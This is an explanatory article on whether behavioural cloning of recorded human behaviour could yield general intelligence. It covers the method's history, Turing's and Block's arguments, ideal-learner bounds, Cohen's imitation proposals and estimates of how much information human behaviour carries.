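# Whether copying recorded human behaviour could produce general intelligence

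## Behavioural cloning and what it is trained to do

Behavioural cloning trains a computer program to act by having it predict what someone else did. An engineer records what a person, or another program, observed at each moment of a task and what they did next. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that gives the same actions for the same observations. Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning, and engineers have used it to steer cars, fly simulated aircraft, control robots and, in a closely related form, write text.

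A person takes in sights and sounds and produces words and movements. With a long enough recording of both, a model trained by behavioural cloning to give the same outputs for the same inputs might also reproduce the abilities behind them, including reasoning and learning. Whether it does so depends first on what the training rewards, which is narrower than the word "cloning" suggests.

### The record and the loss

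The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the imitator copies, and the record is the stored sequence of the demonstrator's inputs and outputs. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), for example, the demonstrator is a search procedure, and a language model learns from its demonstrations to put jobs in order. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a mathematical study of behavioural cloning, allows any demonstrator, including one that is bad at the task.

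A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the observations so far. It can be a table, a set of if-then rules or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The imitator is the trained model in use, which takes the actions it predicts the demonstrator would take.

Behavioural cloning learns a policy by supervised learning, the standard way to train a program on examples that come with answers. A program that sorts photographs, for instance, learns from labelled photographs. In cloning, each example is the history up to some moment, and the label is the demonstrator's next action. The label does not show whether the action was wise or what it was for.

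The usual score for each prediction is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the demonstrator took. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. There is no ceiling: a model that gave zero probability to something the demonstrator did pays an infinite penalty. Training chooses the policy π that minimises the average over the record:

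(1/N) × Σ −log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here N is the number of recorded actions, aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is the history, meaning everything observed and done up to that point. Foster and colleagues write the same sum with the current "state" in place of the history. A state is a description of the present that contains everything that matters for what happens next. In chess, the state is nearly the position of the pieces. A person's situation has no such convenient summary, because what someone does now may depend on a remark they heard last week, so it is safer to condition on the history.

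The policy with the lowest loss is also the one that makes the recorded actions, taken together, most probable, because adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Foster and colleagues use this to show that cloning estimates the demonstrator's distribution over whole sequences of behaviour, and that the estimate improves as the record grows. The simplest form of their proof assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy (realisability), which is a large assumption when the demonstrator is human.

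### A driver who steers left eight times in ten

Suppose the record contains ten occasions on which a driver met the same situation, a fork in the road. The driver steered left on eight of them and right on two. A policy gives left some probability p and right the remaining 1 − p, and its average loss on these ten occasions is:

L(p) = −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, falls to 0.50 at p = 0.8 and rises to 0.93 at p = 0.99. A policy that always chose left would have an infinite loss, because the record contains two right turns. Setting the slope of L to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), so the minimum is at p = 0.8. The best policy therefore reproduces the frequencies in the record. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines the same quantity as the number of times the demonstrator took an action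 in a situation, divided by the number of times the situation came up.

When the imitator runs, it draws an action at random with these probabilities, so over many visits to the fork it goes left about 80 per cent of the time. A programmer may instead have it always take the most probable action, in which case it goes left every time, unlike the driver. If the imitator draws a new action ten times a second and its policy depends only on the current camera image, it will start left, twitch right and start left again. A policy that also takes account of its own last few movements can keep to one branch, because the recorded driver nearly always finished a turn after beginning it.

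The two right turns might have been mistakes, or a passenger might have asked for the station on those two days. The loss is calculated the same way in either case, but what the policy can learn depends on what was recorded. If a microphone recorded the request, a policy conditioned on the history can give right a probability near 1 when the history contains the request and near 0 otherwise, which reduces the loss on these ten occasions from 0.50 towards zero. If the microphone was off, no policy can do better than giving right a probability of 0.2 each time.

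Counting only works where situations repeat, and camera images almost never repeat exactly. In practice the learner is a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The loss is computed only on recorded situations, so the network's behaviour in any other situation depends on how it happens to generalise from them.

### The first clones

Gavenski and colleagues trace behavioural cloning to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that the first version, from 1988, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from human driving. Each picture was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Forks caused much the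 same trouble as just described. The network could output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering swung between them.

Next, the network learned from a human driver. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (around 1990) describes a version in which a person drove the van at about four miles per hour for some five minutes. The network took in the camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and was trained to output the person's current steering direction. Afterwards it could drive the same road, and stretches it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau's *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1993) reports that the system had reached 55 miles per hour.

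Pomerleau anticipated a problem with this scheme. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of steering back to it. He used software to shift and rotate each image, producing 14 further views as if the van were in the wrong place, and calculated the correct steering for each from geometry and a simple model of steering. Part of this early clone's skill therefore came from an engineer's knowledge of what the recording lacked.

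Donald Michie and Claude Sammut came to the method through their interest in skills that people have but cannot explain. Some operators of dockside container cranes, for example, far outperform their colleagues and automatic systems but cannot say how. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls such skills "sub-cognitive" and credits Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie with the first demonstration of behavioural cloning, in 1990, on the task of balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) states the principle that a learning program given enough samples of an expert's inputs and outputs can construct rules that behave like the expert, without the expert having to explain the skill.

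The best-known experiment from this group, published in 1992, used a flight simulator. Three people each flew a set route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control events. A program then built decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, for each of four controls. Much of the work was deciding which aircraft state to pair with each action. Pilots react to something they saw at least a second earlier, and often to something they only expect, so the researchers matched each action with the aircraft's state some time before it, without knowing the true stimulus. They also divided the flight into seven stages by hand and wrote ordinary code to switch between them.

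The resulting autopilot flew the whole route smoothly, but it tended to fail outright when something happened that the pilots' flights had not included. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) attributes this to the autopilot's rules, which only linked situations to actions and contained no representation of a goal.

### What sets it apart from related methods

Behavioural cloning learns from a fixed record, while other kinds of imitation learning go back to the demonstrator during training. In DAgger, an algorithm that Foster and colleagues compare with cloning, the learner acts for itself and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reaches. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road therefore finds out what a driver does there, which five minutes of good driving would never have shown. But the demonstrator has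 to stay available and answer many questions, which is often expensive, and impossible if the person recorded has died.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The learner assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour was roughly the best way to earn some unknown reward, works out what reward would make that true, and then looks for a policy that earns it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot whose designers recovered such a reward from demonstrated footsteps, so that the robot could plan its steps on different terrain. Behavioural cloning would have given the robot only the demonstrated steps to copy. But the inference can go wrong, because people are often tired, mistaken or undecided, and a learner that assumes their behaviour is nearly optimal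 will attribute to them goals they do not have.

Copying actions and inferring rewards are not entirely separate methods. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) derives a training objective that adds a term to the cloning loss to account for later steps. The term's weight is adjustable, and setting it to zero leaves only cloning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used both approaches together on recorded interactions between people.

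Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator, because it trains a policy on the results of its own actions, scored by a reward. Researchers have used both reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning to balance a pole on a cart. Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, used a program called BOXES, which divides the possible positions and speeds of the pole and cart into compartments and assigns each one a push to the left or right. The program runs until the pole falls, changes some of the assignments and tries again. It can find a way of balancing that nobody has shown it. The 1990 clone learned from a person's recorded pushes, and its training gave no credit for keeping the pole up longer, though a clone may still turn out steadier than its trainer.

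### Text as a record

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. A base model is one trained only to do this, on a large body of text. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the tokens so far as the history and the next token as the action. Training then maximises the log probability of each token the writer actually wrote, which is the same objective as behavioural cloning. If eight writers in ten follow a certain passage with one word and two with another, the best policy gives those words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the driver example.

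Sammut and colleagues built a separate clone for each pilot, because one pilot held altitude with the throttle and another might do it with the elevators. A language model is instead trained on text from millions of authors, and has to infer from the page which sort of author it is continuing. The text also seldom includes what its authors saw. A laboratory report leaves out most of what happened at the bench, and a letter may answer another that is not in the collection. As with the switched-off microphone in the earlier example, most of the inputs were not recorded, so the model has to reconstruct them from other outputs or spread its probability over the possibilities.

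### General intelligence, and what today's models can show

General intelligence means the ability to learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can, including work new to them. ALVINN lacked this breadth, since Pomerleau found it more efficient to train separate networks for separate kinds of road. Even a broad program would fall short if it could do everything in the record it was trained on but could not learn a subject that the record left out.

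The leading language models are no longer trained by imitation alone. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the usual sequence: a model first learns to predict text, then imitates a smaller set of chosen examples, and then undergoes reinforcement learning, often with rewards based on human preferences. Smaller projects follow a similar order. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), a model first cloned the written reasoning of a stronger language model and then underwent reinforcement learning. Osa and colleagues note that AlphaGo, an earlier program that beat a human master at Go, also started from a network trained on human games. An impressive result from such a system is therefore weak evidence of what copying alone can achieve, unless someone has also tested the model before the later training.

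## The argument that fitting human behaviour is enough

Since the leading language models have had other training besides imitation, the case for copying as a route to general intelligence rests largely on an argument from principle. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that behaves as an intelligent person would in every situation is intelligent.
2. A person's behaviour is a probability distribution over actions, given the history of what they have taken in and done.
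3. A flexible enough learner with enough data recovers that distribution.
4. A model trained on enough of a person's behaviour is therefore generally intelligent.

The main objection to premise 1 is a thought experiment about a machine that answers from a stored table. Premise 2 is open to doubt because cameras and microphones miss much of what a person takes in and already knows. Most of the practical objections are to premise 3. Records are finite, a clone's small mistakes can lead it into situations the record doesn't cover, and a network may learn what a person knew without gaining the ability to learn more. In other disputes, both sides largely accept the conclusion but disagree about whether an imitator could surpass the people it copies and whether copying would be a cheaper or safer way to build AI than the alternatives.

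Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. Whatever goes on in a person's head, one can ask how likely someone with a given past is to say yes rather than no. The driver who steered left eight times in ten is a simple case. The premise allows habits to change, because the probabilities depend on the person's whole history. Someone who has just read a chapter on contract law will answer some questions differently than they would have an hour earlier, and a policy that matched them at both times would have to reflect what the chapter taught. The premise is less secure if "history" includes only what the instruments recorded.

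The conclusion follows only if premises 1 and 3 cover the same situations. Premise 1 covers every situation, including unrecorded ones such as a fire in the building or a first lesson in Hungarian. If premise 3 holds only for situations like those in the record, the model may match the person only on ordinary days. In that case, premise 1 gives no reason to call it intelligent.

### Turing's test

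In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of intelligence by behaviour alone. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and offered that question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Later writers usually describe a simpler version, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

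Typed messages hide the contestants' looks and voices but let the interrogator raise nearly any subject. Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the imaginary respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that answered such questions instantly and without error would be easy to identify. Behavioural cloning is similar because the log loss penalises a model that fails to predict a person's mistakes.

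Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough to show intelligence, but did not treat failure as showing its absence. He conceded that a machine might play badly because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. He thought this need not trouble anyone if some machine played well. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. That standard is much lower than the one in premise 1, because five minutes of typing covers very few of the situations a person can meet.

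### Block's stored table

The philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect performance would not be enough. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, started from a stricter definition than Turing's, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks at all. He then described a machine that would meet the definition without being intelligent. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*

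Block imagined a large, well-funded team writing down every conversation that people could type in an hour where one party's replies make sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what a particular person, Block's fictional Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

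Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of it. He compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and who looks brilliant without needing to be good at chess. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

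A clone also owes its replies to other people, but Block did not think this alone disqualifies a machine from being intelligent. He thought that if its makers gave it general means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own although their parents did much to produce it. It therefore matters whether fitting the record has given a clone such means or only a store of answers.

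Block extended the example from typed conversation to a whole robot. He argued that eyes and ears can distinguish only so finely, so a finite number of possible inputs can reach them in a given time, and a team could in principle list a response to each sequence. The list would be enormous even for a crude sensor such as ALVINN's camera, whose images had only 960 pixels. If each pixel could only be black or white, a single frame could be any of 2⁹⁶⁰ images, or about 10²⁸⁹.

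### How large the table would be

The table would be impossible to build even if it covered only text. A conversation of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, could be any of 27¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Most of these are gibberish. On Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or 10³⁰¹, would read as English. For an hour's talk, Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each.

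He replied that the number does not matter. He was disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and one logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim, even if nobody could ever build it. He added that physics might allow infinitely divisible matter somewhere in the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the important fact about the table is its size, which is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Doubling the length squares the number of entries. A machine's resource needs may grow this fast or much more slowly, depending on how it works, so a defender of behavioural tests can add a limit on this growth to the definition of intelligence. Block had anticipated this response and replied that a limit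 on internal resources is already a condition on how the machine works, which was the point he had set out to establish.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argued that the test can detect this internal property from outside. No table can hold more information than the universe can. Physical theory suggests a limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, and Shieber generously allowed 10²⁰⁰. A table for conversations carrying n bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, so the largest possible table could cover conversations of only about 670 bits. At one bit per character, that is 670 characters, or about 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. If the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters.

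A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations, so Shieber also needed a reason to infer a general capacity from a sample. He compares the problem to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red is unlikely to cover less than half of the board. Suppose a judge picks k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. If the machine could do this in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of such a result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table small enough to fit in the universe would cover a negligible share of long conversations, so it would fail almost at once.

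Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable, but shows that no physically possible machine could pass the test using a complete table. He does not claim that passing proves intelligence. His argument is much stronger for real models than for machines the size of the universe. A network with a trillion adjustable 16-bit numbers stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and by Shieber's reckoning a table of that size would cover only about 44 characters of conversation. If such a network replies sensibly in long conversations on arbitrary subjects, it must be working out most of its replies rather than looking them up.

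However, the judge's questions have to be unpredictable. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner asks only about subjects the machine's makers have prepared, and the transcript convinces onlookers without good reason. The same doubt applies to an imitator that answers only questions like those in its record.

Block also described machines that don't rely solely on a table. One would combine a modest set of stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which answered any remark about a father with a stock line such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" This machine might do as well as many real people, who get bored and stop listening. Another would have no table and would instead calculate the motion of every particle in a particular person's body and move a robot accordingly. Block thought this machine would not be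 intelligent either, but that is much less clear than it is for the table. Shieber reports that Block later said a similar claim about simulating a person's psychology went too far.

If general intelligence is defined by what a system can learn and do, none of these cases refutes premise 1. A machine that behaved like an able person in every situation would learn new subjects and do new work, whether or not philosophers agreed that it was thinking. Block's table is a stronger objection to the inference people make when they test such machines, that good behaviour on some occasions means good behaviour on all of them. Shieber's argument supports that inference when the test is a random sample of conversation, but a test whose questions come from the same source as the training data is not a random sample.

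### An ideal learner

Turing's paper also bears on premise 3. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, if the programmer has a table of how that machine changes state. If people are near enough to machines of this kind, then for any given person there is a program that behaves as they do. But nobody has such a table for a person, and a recording contains only inputs and outputs, so the learner has to find the program from those.

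The strongest version of premise 3 relies on an ideal learner that considers every program. Ray Solomonoff proposed this general method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a version in which the candidates are programs that compute policies. The learner gives each program a starting weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple policies start with a large advantage. To predict the next action, the learner takes the weighted average of the programs' predictions. After each action, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

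Suppose, for example, that one program gives the driver at the fork a probability of 0.5 for each direction, and another, three bits longer, gives left 0.8 and right 0.2. The longer program starts with one-eighth of the shorter one's weight. After eight left turns and two right turns, the shorter program has given the sequence a probability of 0.00098 and the longer one 0.0067, about seven times as much, so their weights are now nearly equal. After ten more visits with the same results, the longer program's weight is about six times the shorter one's.

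The learner's total error has an upper limit, and the proof is short. Let P be the probability that the demonstrator's true policy gives to all the recorded actions together, and M the probability that the mixture gives them. The mixture is a weighted sum in which the true policy appears with its starting weight w. None of the other terms is negative, so:

M ≥ w × P

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives:

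−log M ≤ −log P + log(1/w)

The left side is the learner's total log loss. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the demonstrator's true probabilities from the start. The learner's extra loss therefore never exceeds log(1/w), however long the record grows. If the shortest program for the true policy has L bits, this limit is about L bits. The average extra loss per action therefore shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

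For this guarantee, realisability requires only that some program computes the person's probabilities. It is a stronger assumption for a neural network of fixed size. Since a policy takes the whole history as its input, the candidates include programs that simulate a person learning, changing their mind or growing old.

The guarantee may still be weak for a record of practical size. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's typing has a billion bits. Someone who pressed one key a second for 16 hours a day would produce about 210 million actions in ten years. The limit on extra loss would then average about 4.75 bits per action, which is about the loss from guessing at random among 27 keys. The learner might do far better than this limit, and starting from knowledge of other people would help, but the theorem alone does not guarantee a smaller loss.

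The theorem does not account for how much computation the mixture would require. No computer can run the full mixture, because that would mean running every possible program, and no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the list to programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input, which makes the calculation possible but only marginally more practical. The gap between ideal learners and those engineers can build is central to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's doubts about copying the ability to learn.

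The theorem also leaves open how the mixture behaves on inputs unlike the recorded ones. Suppose two programs agree on every recorded history and differ only in what they do in a fire. Each recorded observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. This often helps, because a program that copies the person faithfully until next Tuesday and then types nonsense needs extra bits to describe the change, and so starts with less weight. But people do have real exceptions in their behaviour. If someone would act out of character in a fire, and the record contains no fire, a program without that reaction may well be shorter than the true one, and would then get more weight. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues find no clear grounds for choosing one language over another.

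### A household at a keyboard

Michael Cohen, that paper's first author, had earlier turned the argument into a plan in his post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer that shows them images, videos, sound files and other material, to which they can respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that arrives between one keystroke and the next is an observation. A learner fits the policy of the group as a whole. Cohen added that the group could be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

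Treating the keyboard as the demonstrator's boundary makes the recording much easier. The residents' conversations over breakfast then count as part of the demonstrator's internal workings, like one person's private thoughts, and the learner only has to predict what the residents type. But anything else that reaches them from outside, such as a newspaper or a telephone call, would still affect their typing without appearing in the record.

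Once the policy was good enough, the engineers would stop updating it from new recordings and run very many copies of it, each much faster than human thought. Cohen asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, perhaps by helping to police such projects around the world. Commenters on the post dispute whether the plan would be cheap or safe enough to work.

For the learning step, Cohen assumed unlimited computing power and a set of candidate policies that includes the true one. He proposed keeping only the most probable policy, because one policy runs far faster than a mixture of thousands. This greatly weakens the theoretical guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that error limits usually grow with log(1/w) for a full mixture, but with 1/w for a single best guess. For a policy that takes L bits to write down, the limit is about L with the mixture and about 2ᴸ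 with the single guess.

Freezing the policy also brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The frozen policy could still respond to new events, since it takes the history as its input. But if a copy ran a hundred times faster than a person, it would go through a century of experience in a year. The record of the household might cover only a few years, so it would not show how the residents behave after that much experience.

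In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that the model only has to predict people in the situations it will be used in. If its job is to look at a video file and report anything suspicious, it doesn't have to predict how the same people would run a spy agency. This makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy, because the engineers can record the kind of work they want done. But it gives up generality, and premise 1 doesn't cover a model that copies people well only while they review videos.

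### An imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues deal with unfamiliar situations by continuing to update the policy as it acts. Their imitator can hand over to the demonstrator at any moment and learns from what the demonstrator then does, so the method, like DAgger, is not behavioural cloning. Earlier mathematical work had assumed that training consists of separate episodes, each starting afresh. Cohen and colleagues assume one continuous history with no resets. They give the example of a sales representative who writes to possible clients and cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

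The imitator weighs its hypotheses about the demonstrator as the ideal learner does, but instead of averaging their predictions, it finds the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives each action. It takes each action with that probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose three leading hypotheses give probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 for going left at the fork, and the rest for going right. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, so it goes left 70 per cent of the time, right 20 per cent, and asks in the remaining 10 per cent. If a child runs into the road and the record contains nothing similar, the hypotheses may differ sharply. One might give braking 0.95 and swerving 0.05, and another the reverse. The lowest probability for each action is then 0.05, so the imitator asks 90 per cent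 of the time.

The imitator chooses the leading hypotheses by ranking them all by weight. It includes a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a fixed number. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses, so the imitator is more cautious and asks for help more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is again the true policy's starting weight. They also prove that requests for help become steadily rarer and that, if the true policy stays in the group, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's.

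A further theorem limits the risk of disasters. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, again provided that the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses. The upper bound on the imitator's probability falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's own probability, and it loosens as the running time grows. The bound does not depend on how bad the event is, so it is useful even when no one can put a limit on the possible harm. The theorem also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who would leave on learning that a machine had written the letters would break that condition.

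Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency with three clients. Whenever a client wanted a restaurant, the agent answered yes or no to four questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each client had a preferred frequency for each answer and would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching those frequencies. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of requests.

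That is far better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking. With the travel agency's settings and equal starting weights for all hypotheses, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it would allow the imitator to ask at every one of the 32,768 steps. The limit is much higher for a demonstrator as complicated as a person, because it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. A policy that takes L bits to write down has a limit of around 2⁴ᴸ, compared with about L for the total error of the ideal mixture. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing. They suggest, with only an informal argument, that having the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before acting would usually help a great deal by ruling out most of the wrong hypotheses early.

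The method also needs the demonstrator to remain available and the demonstrator's true policy to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues accept that the second condition is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that an imitator whose best hypothesis is only nearly right would still avoid disasters that are unlikely under that hypothesis, but they have not proved it.

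## How much of a person a recording fixes

A longer record should bring an imitator closer to the person it copies. One can judge how long the record would have to be by estimating how much information a lifetime of behaviour contains and comparing that with how much there is to learn about the person.

### A lifetime at ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English carries about one bit per character, so typing carries about 10 bits per second. The estimate excludes how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. Other activities give figures of the same order: about 5 bits per second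 for memorising binary digits, 12 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, and 39 for speech.

At 10 bits per second, a person's behaviour over 50 years of 16-hour waking days comes to about 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.3 gigabytes. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits for the strength of each. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, nearly 50,000 times as much as the behaviour. If copying a person meant recovering every synapse, a lifetime's record would contain far too little information.

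But an imitator needs only the person's policy, and many different arrangements of synapses may produce the same one. Zheng and Meister also argue that the brain stores much less than its capacity. The genome contains about 6 × 10⁹ bits, a generous upper limit on the information a person is born with. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a century would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The total is less than 5 gigabytes, so 1.3 gigabytes of recorded behaviour no longer looks far too small. Most of the genome is also the same in everyone, and a learner can learn English or arithmetic from other people's records, so it needs this person's record only for what is particular to them.

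These figures depend on what counts as information. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but says that unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measure counts choices between actions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn, and the measure leaves out the many finer adjustments their fingers make. A robot would need such details to turn the cube, although a clone that only types would not.

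The estimate can also be too high. When a typist copies a manuscript, nearly all the information in the keystrokes comes from the manuscript, and very little is about the typist. Any recording contains little information about a person when the situation largely determines what the person does.

The record must also include the person's sensory inputs, which are far larger. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second. At that rate, 50 years of waking life would fill about 130 million gigabytes. The learner would have to work out which ten or so of every billion bits the person was responding to.

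### Policies that agree on the record

Suppose a person's whole policy were a list of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the record contained 60 of the answers. About a trillion policies (2⁴⁰) would fit the record perfectly and differ only on the other 40 questions. They would all have the same log loss on the record, so the data could not single out the person's policy, a problem called underdetermination. How the learner answers the remaining questions then depends on its built-in biases. The ideal learner favours short programs, and a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

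Knowledge of other people can narrow the choice considerably. Zheng and Meister use Twenty Questions as an illustration, since the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from about a million. If people came in only a million types, and the learner already knew them all, 20 answers could be enough to predict everything else a person would say. Real people don't come in types, so the learner has to guess how far the usual patterns apply to a particular person. Its guesses will be worst where that person is unusual in ways the recording doesn't show.

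Even when the record distinguishes two policies, the difference in their scores may be small. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options. One pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds reverse without warning halfway through. Imagine a participant who picks the first option 55 times, notices the change and then picks the second 45 times. A rule that repeats the previous choice with probability 0.99 predicts all but one of the 99 later choices well, for an average loss of about 0.06. But the rule ignores rewards, so when it plays the task itself, it may stay with the worse option long after the odds have changed. A rule that tracked rewards would predict the participant's switch better, but the switch is only one choice in a hundred, and training can easily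 miss it.

### Simulations of particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested how much a learner that already knows a lot about people in general can learn about one person from a short record. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. They did not train the model on the individual, so this was not behavioural cloning of each person. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, which by the typist's measure is some 32,000 bits, or three-millionths of the lifetime total.

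On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations gave the participant's exact answer 69 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 27 per cent. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers only 81 per cent of the time. Dividing each simulation's accuracy by its participant's consistency gives an average of 0.85. Simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interview closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 1. Removing 80 per cent of each transcript lowered the score only to 0.79.

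The interviews helped less in games played for money, where the simulations' average error was not significantly smaller than that of simulations given only demographic facts. Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments on both the people and the simulations. The average effect sizes in the two groups correlated at 0.98, but one of the five effects was much larger than the others, and five is a small number to base a correlation on. The simulations also exaggerated every effect, in one experiment showing 2.97 standard deviations where people showed 0.33. The method therefore predicted individuals' attitudes fairly well, but it was better at ranking average effects than at estimating their size.

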